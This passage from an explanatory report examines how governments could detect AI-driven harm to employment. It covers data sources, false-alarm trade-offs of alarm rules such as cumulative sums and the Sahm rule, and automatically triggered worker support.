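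Goldschlag also proposes using the National Directory of New Hires, which could be both fast and nearly complete. The directory exists mainly to help collect child support. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month. If statisticians could link the directory to workers' ages and occupations, a sharp fall in hiring among people in their early twenties could show up within about two months. Some of Goldschlag's proposals would require changes to data-sharing rules.

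Manning's committee deals with a different delay, the time economists take to agree on a cause. A standing group could not settle whether remote work or AI reduced junior hiring, but its members could say in advance what evidence would change their minds, and outsiders could compare their forecasts with what happened.

### The government units

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. In April 2026 an official told FedScoop (2026) that the hub would open in "the coming months", with private data that companies had not shared before. In December the department's *AI workforce hub* page still described what the hub would do once it was set up.

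In the meantime, the Labor Department has signed memorandums of understanding with several technology firms, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026), and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon are among the companies sharing data. Keith Sonderling, then acting Labor Secretary and since confirmed by the Senate, told Axios that "the government does not have the data" and said the findings would be public. The companies are to report how businesses use AI and how they expect adoption to develop, which would help explain a fall in employment but would not measure one.

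The arrangement relies on firms that sell AI to describe its effects to a department whose head has already predicted more help for workers and new jobs. Publishing the methods and letting outside researchers check the data would reduce the risk of bias. The Federal Reserve may provide a second opinion. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, set up a task force in the summer of 2026 to look for more timely data.

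Britain's AI and the Future of Work Unit, launched in January 2026, has a remit closer to raising an alarm. *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026) reported that it would give timely advice on when to introduce new policies, with help from a panel drawn from businesses and trade unions. A minister told the House of Lords in February that the unit monitored effects on the labour market in real time, according to Hansard's *AI* (2026). That is hard to do with British data because the monthly payroll-tax count does not record occupations, and the Labour Force Survey, which does, has had very low response rates. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledged that the evidence could not yet answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

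| Monitor | What it would catch first | Age of the figures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and ADP dashboard | Fewer young staff in exposed occupations | About two months | Leaves out firms that opened or closed |
| Job adverts | Hiring freezes | Days or weeks | Adverts are not jobs |
| AI companies' usage data | Tasks moving to AI | Depends on the company | Own customers only, and no data on jobs |
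| Linked wage records | Fewer hires, by industry and age | About nine months | Mostly no occupations, and no freelancers |
| New-hires directory (proposed) | Fewer people starting jobs | A month or two | Needs linking, and perhaps new rules on access |
| US research hub (not yet open) | Adoption of AI by businesses | Not yet known | Companies choose what to share |
| Britain's unit | Depends on the data it obtains | Depends on the data it obtains | Weak data on occupations |

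### The price of a faster alarm

Suppose that a statistical office tracks how far unemployment among workers exposed to AI has risen relative to other workers. In normal times this gap averages zero, but each month's figure varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. That is fairly realistic, since comparing two groups that each contain a quarter of the workers in the US household survey gives a standard error of at least 0.26 points in a single month. AI then starts to do harm, and the true gap widens by 0.1 points a month.

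The office decides to raise the alarm when a single month's figure reaches 0.8, two standard deviations above normal. The true gap reaches that level in month 8. Chance alone produces a figure that high in about 2.3 per cent of months, so in a year with no harm:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.023)¹² ≈ 24 per cent

A lower limit catches the harm sooner and raises more false alarms.

| Alarm rule | True gap reaches the limit | Chance of a false alarm in a harmless year |
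|---|---|---|
| One month at 0.4 | Month 4 | 87% |
| One month at 0.8 | Month 8 | 24% |
| One month at 1.2 | Month 12 | 2% |
| Three-month average at 0.46 | Month 6 | Just under 20% |

Averaging helps because chance errors partly cancel out. The standard error of a three-month average is 0.4 ÷ √3, or 0.23, so a limit of two standard errors is 0.46 instead of 0.8. The average lags the latest figure by a month because it includes the two previous months, but it still crosses its limit about two months sooner than the monthly figure does.

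These are the months in which the true gap reaches the limit. The alarm would often come earlier, because a reading can exceed the limit by chance while the true gap is still growing towards it. The single-month rule at 0.8 would trigger an alarm by month 6 about 64 per cent of the time.

Publication adds to the delay. In the US household survey, a three-month average that crossed its limit in June would reach officials in early July. Linked wage records have almost no sampling error, but they come out three quarters later, so even a perfect signal from the first quarter would not arrive until December. For a gap growing at this speed, the noisy monthly figures would give the earlier warning.

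The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common the harm is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that harm begins in a given year, and that the 0.8 rule always catches it within twelve months. Out of 100 years, the rule would raise true alarms in about ten and false alarms in about 22 of the other 90, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be real.

#### Adding up small excesses

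A single-month rule discards information, because five readings in a row of 0.6 would not trigger it, although they are very unlikely to be chance. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the excesses instead, for use in factory quality control. The cumulative-sum rule keeps a running total S:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here xₜ is this month's reading, k is an allowance for ordinary variation and h is the alarm limit. Each month the office adds the reading to the total and subtracts the allowance. It resets a negative total to zero so that a long quiet period cannot hide a later problem. The usual choice for k is half the change the office wants to detect. The worked case below uses k = 0.2 and h = 1.6 and leaves out chance errors.

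| Month | Reading | Reading minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in month 8, as with the single-month rule, but false alarms occur about once every 28 years, according to a standard approximation. That is roughly 3 per cent of harmless years, compared with 24 per cent under the single-month rule. If harm begins in one year out of ten, nearly four in five alarms would be real. The office could instead lower the threshold h to 0.8, which would bring the warning forward to month 6 but produce about as many false alarms as the single-month rule.

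The calculation assumes that each month's error is independent and that the office knows what the figures would normally be, but neither assumption is quite true of job figures. The household survey interviews the same households in several months, so an unusual sample can push the running total up repeatedly. The payroll survey overcounted jobs month after month in 2024, and a running total would have added up that error just as it would a real change.

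Knowing the normal level is harder. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations had been falling relative to other jobs since mid-2020. A cumulative-sum alarm that took mid-2020 as normal would almost certainly have gone off before ChatGPT came out. It would have correctly detected a change, but it would not have helped identify what had changed.

Stanford's second monitor has a similar weakness. Its Transformation Tracker uses fixed rules to classify twelve national indicators by how strongly they suggest that AI is driving explosive growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two was capital's share of income, which the Lab describes as continuing a long-running upward trend, so it might well have received the same rating without AI.

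### What the Sahm rule got right and wrong

The best-known alarm rule in labour statistics is for recessions. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed it in 2019 as a way to start payments to households automatically, without waiting for Congress. It compares two averages:

Sahm reading = latest three-month average of the unemployment rate − lowest three-month average in the previous twelve months

A reading of 0.5 points or more signals that a recession has begun. According to *Has the Recession Started?* (2024), the rule detected every US recession between January 1960 and December 2022 and raised no false alarms. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) gives its average detection delay as 2.7 months and its maximum as seven. By comparison, the official committee took a year to announce the recession that began in December 2007.

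In July 2024, the three-month average unemployment rate reached 4.13 per cent, 0.53 points above its low of 3.60. Sahm said at once that "this time really could be different" (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). By April 2026 the committee had declared no recession for 2024 or 2025 (DataSetIQ, 2026, *The Sahm Rule Explained*). A common explanation is that unemployment had risen largely because more people, many of them recent immigrants, were looking for work, and less because employers were dismissing staff.

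The signal was useful even though it was a false warning of recession. Later revisions cut recorded job growth for 2024 by more than a third, so treating the alarm as a reason to examine the labour market more closely would have been better than trusting the initial payroll figures.

The rule also did worse outside the period when it had looked perfect. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) lists false alarms in 1934, 1947 and 1959, and finds that the rule detected only four of eleven recessions in Japan. Japanese unemployment moves less, probably because firms there tend to cut hours and hiring before they dismiss people. Unemployment could also be a poor measure for detecting AI's effects, which so far seem to come through hiring as well.

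The Sahm rule would miss a slow harm. Because it compares unemployment only with the previous twelve months, its starting point moves up as unemployment rises. Apart from random variation, if the rate climbed by 0.4 points a year, the reading would stay at 0.4, below the threshold. Unemployment could go from 4 to 8 per cent in ten years without triggering the rule. A cumulative sum with a fixed starting point would detect that rise, though it would have to allow for ordinary changes in the normal rate. In November 2026, with unemployment half a point lower than a year earlier, the Sahm reading was probably close to zero, even though a smaller share of adults had jobs.

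*Has the Recession Started?* proposes a faster version, the Michez rule, that also uses job vacancies. Unemployment rises and vacancies fall in a recession, so the rule signals one only when the indicator that has worsened less passes a threshold. This means a chance movement in one series cannot trigger it. If two independent indicators are each at least two standard deviations worse than normal in 2.3 per cent of months, both are in only about 0.05 per cent of months. The threshold can therefore be lower without causing more false alarms, which cuts the average delay from 2.7 months to 1.2.

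An AI monitor could borrow the idea, for example by raising the alarm only when both job adverts and payroll employment fall among young workers in exposed occupations. That would remove many chance alarms, but not false alarms caused by interest rates or remote work, which could push both series down together.

An alarm for AI harm to the labour market could not take its threshold from recession rules. Sahm's half-point threshold and the Michez limit are based on past recessions, of which the United States has had about a dozen since the Second World War. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* keeps only rules that made no mistakes on past data, then checks them on later years. There is no similar record of AI shocks on which to calibrate a rule. A government would have to set the limit according to how many false alarms it could tolerate, and the 2024 signal suggests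 that even a perfect record over 62 years is weak protection against them.

### Support that starts automatically

The United States has had an automatic trigger of this kind since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme lengthens unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is both high and clearly above its level in earlier years. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that the triggers can activate late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. The main trigger counts people claiming benefits, so graduates who have never had a job do not affect it.

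Anthropic proposes making such extensions automatic and uniform across states, as part of a wider plan that uses the unemployment rate as its "primary trigger". At about 5 per cent, the government would offer wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of people who take a worse-paid job after losing one, along with training grants and tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles. It would also give people investment accounts. At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment insurance and make payments to people who had used up their benefits. Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement at this level, if they applied to every firm. For unemployment above any past peak, Anthropic considers new taxes and ways to share income but does not settle on any.

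The choice of trigger fits poorly with Anthropic's own forecasts. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* models several futures. In the middle one, employment in office and other cognitive occupations falls 3.9 per cent from its mid-2026 level by 2030, but unemployment is only 4.6 per cent, against 3.8 per cent without AI. That is below the plan's first level and less than half its second. A rise from November 2026's 4.0 per cent to 10 per cent would mean about 10 million more people out of work. Anthropic says governments should also watch participation, wages and labour's share, but gives no figures for them.

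In April 2026, OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* made a similar proposal for cash, training and wage insurance that would expand when disruption "exceeds defined thresholds". The support would end when conditions stabilised, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's summary does not say what the thresholds would be or which statistics they would use, which is the hardest part to decide.

Both companies sell the technology whose effects the support is meant to cushion, and they lose nothing under a high trigger until it is reached. This is a reason to examine the numbers closely, but not to reject automatic triggers, which economists proposed for ordinary recessions long before either company existed.

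A trigger saves the months that a legislature spends debating, but the policies then take time to work.

| Policy | What delays the benefit | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Old state computer systems | Helped families keep spending in two recessions, and did little to discourage job searches |
| Wage insurance | Workers must first find a new job | Good in the United States, weaker in Canada and Germany |
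| Retraining | Length of the course and of the job search after it | Mixed for general programmes, good for some tied to particular employers |
| Investment accounts | Years of growth | Little use to people who lose jobs soon |

During the pandemic, some states took months to carry out emergency extensions of unemployment benefits, and governments made billions of dollars in improper payments. Retraining takes even longer to help people. David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes in 2018 and found average effects close to zero in the first year, with clearer gains two or three years after people finished. If the alarm sounded in month 8 and immediately triggered a six-month course, most of the benefit would arrive about three years after the harm began.

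Anthropic accepts this for its investment accounts, which it says must start before any disruption is visible. The same reasoning applies to computer systems and training places. In December 2026 a task force set up by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker NVIDIA urged institutions to design or carry out 19 measures, ideally within 12 to 24 months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*. Such preparations take roughly that long, and a government that waited for an alarm would only then begin them.

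### Acting before proof

The case for acting early is like the case for fire insurance, which households buy without evidence of a fire because the premium is small compared with the possible loss. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the size and speed of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. In *No-Regrets Bets*, Fain (2026) reports that Rachel Lipson wants more help for early-career workers even if AI's effect on jobs turns out to be limited.

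The opposing argument is that early help may go to the wrong people. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiologists are now in greater demand than ever, and a subsidy to retrain them would have been wasted. The essay also cites research on telephone operators, whose work machines took over in the twentieth century. The operators suffered, but later generations of young people found other jobs. Today's graduates may likewise adapt more easily than mid-career workers.

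British data give the objection some support. British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* found that AI-exposed occupations had gained a few jobs while employment in the least exposed, such as bricklaying and street cleaning, had fallen by 2 to 4 per cent. A scheme that retrained office workers for trades because AI could not do that work would have sent them towards shrinking occupations.

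An invented example shows how much the value of acting early depends on whether the money reaches the right people. An early programme costs $10 billion and, if serious harm arrives, prevents $60 billion of lost earnings, or $30 billion if half the money goes to the wrong people. A government that waits for proof spends the $10 billion only if the harm comes, and spends it on the right people, but by then it can prevent at most $30 billion of losses. The table gives the expected net benefit of each choice.

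| Chance of serious harm | Act now, well aimed | Act now, half misdirected | Wait for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$4bn | −$7bn | +$2bn |
| 25% | +$5bn | −$2.5bn | +$5bn |
| 50% | +$20bn | +$5bn | +$10bn |

On these figures, a well-aimed programme is better than waiting once the chance of harm passes 25 per cent, and a badly aimed one never is. But if the dispute over causes lasted for years, so that late action prevented only $12 billion of losses, even the badly aimed programme would be better than waiting when the chance of harm was above about 36 per cent. Economists have already argued for more than a year about whether AI explains the gap among young workers, so a long delay may be the more realistic assumption.

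The figures also rest on the assumption that a programme has to be aimed at people harmed by AI. The Argument proposes strengthening unemployment insurance for everyone instead, since it already exists in every state and pays out whatever caused the job loss. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* likewise favours expanding programmes for all unemployed workers, without making them prove that AI took their jobs. Better benefit systems would also be useful in an ordinary recession, so little of the money would be wasted if AI did no harm. This is the strongest form of early action because it doesn't depend on a correct forecast or on agreement about what caused the job losses.

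Unemployment insurance normally excludes freelancers and graduates who have not yet been hired, so the programme that best avoids guessing about AI would miss the young people for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. Anthropic's plan includes payments to new entrants who have searched for work for some time without success. These would require no proof that AI was to blame, but they would begin only when unemployment was around 10 per cent.
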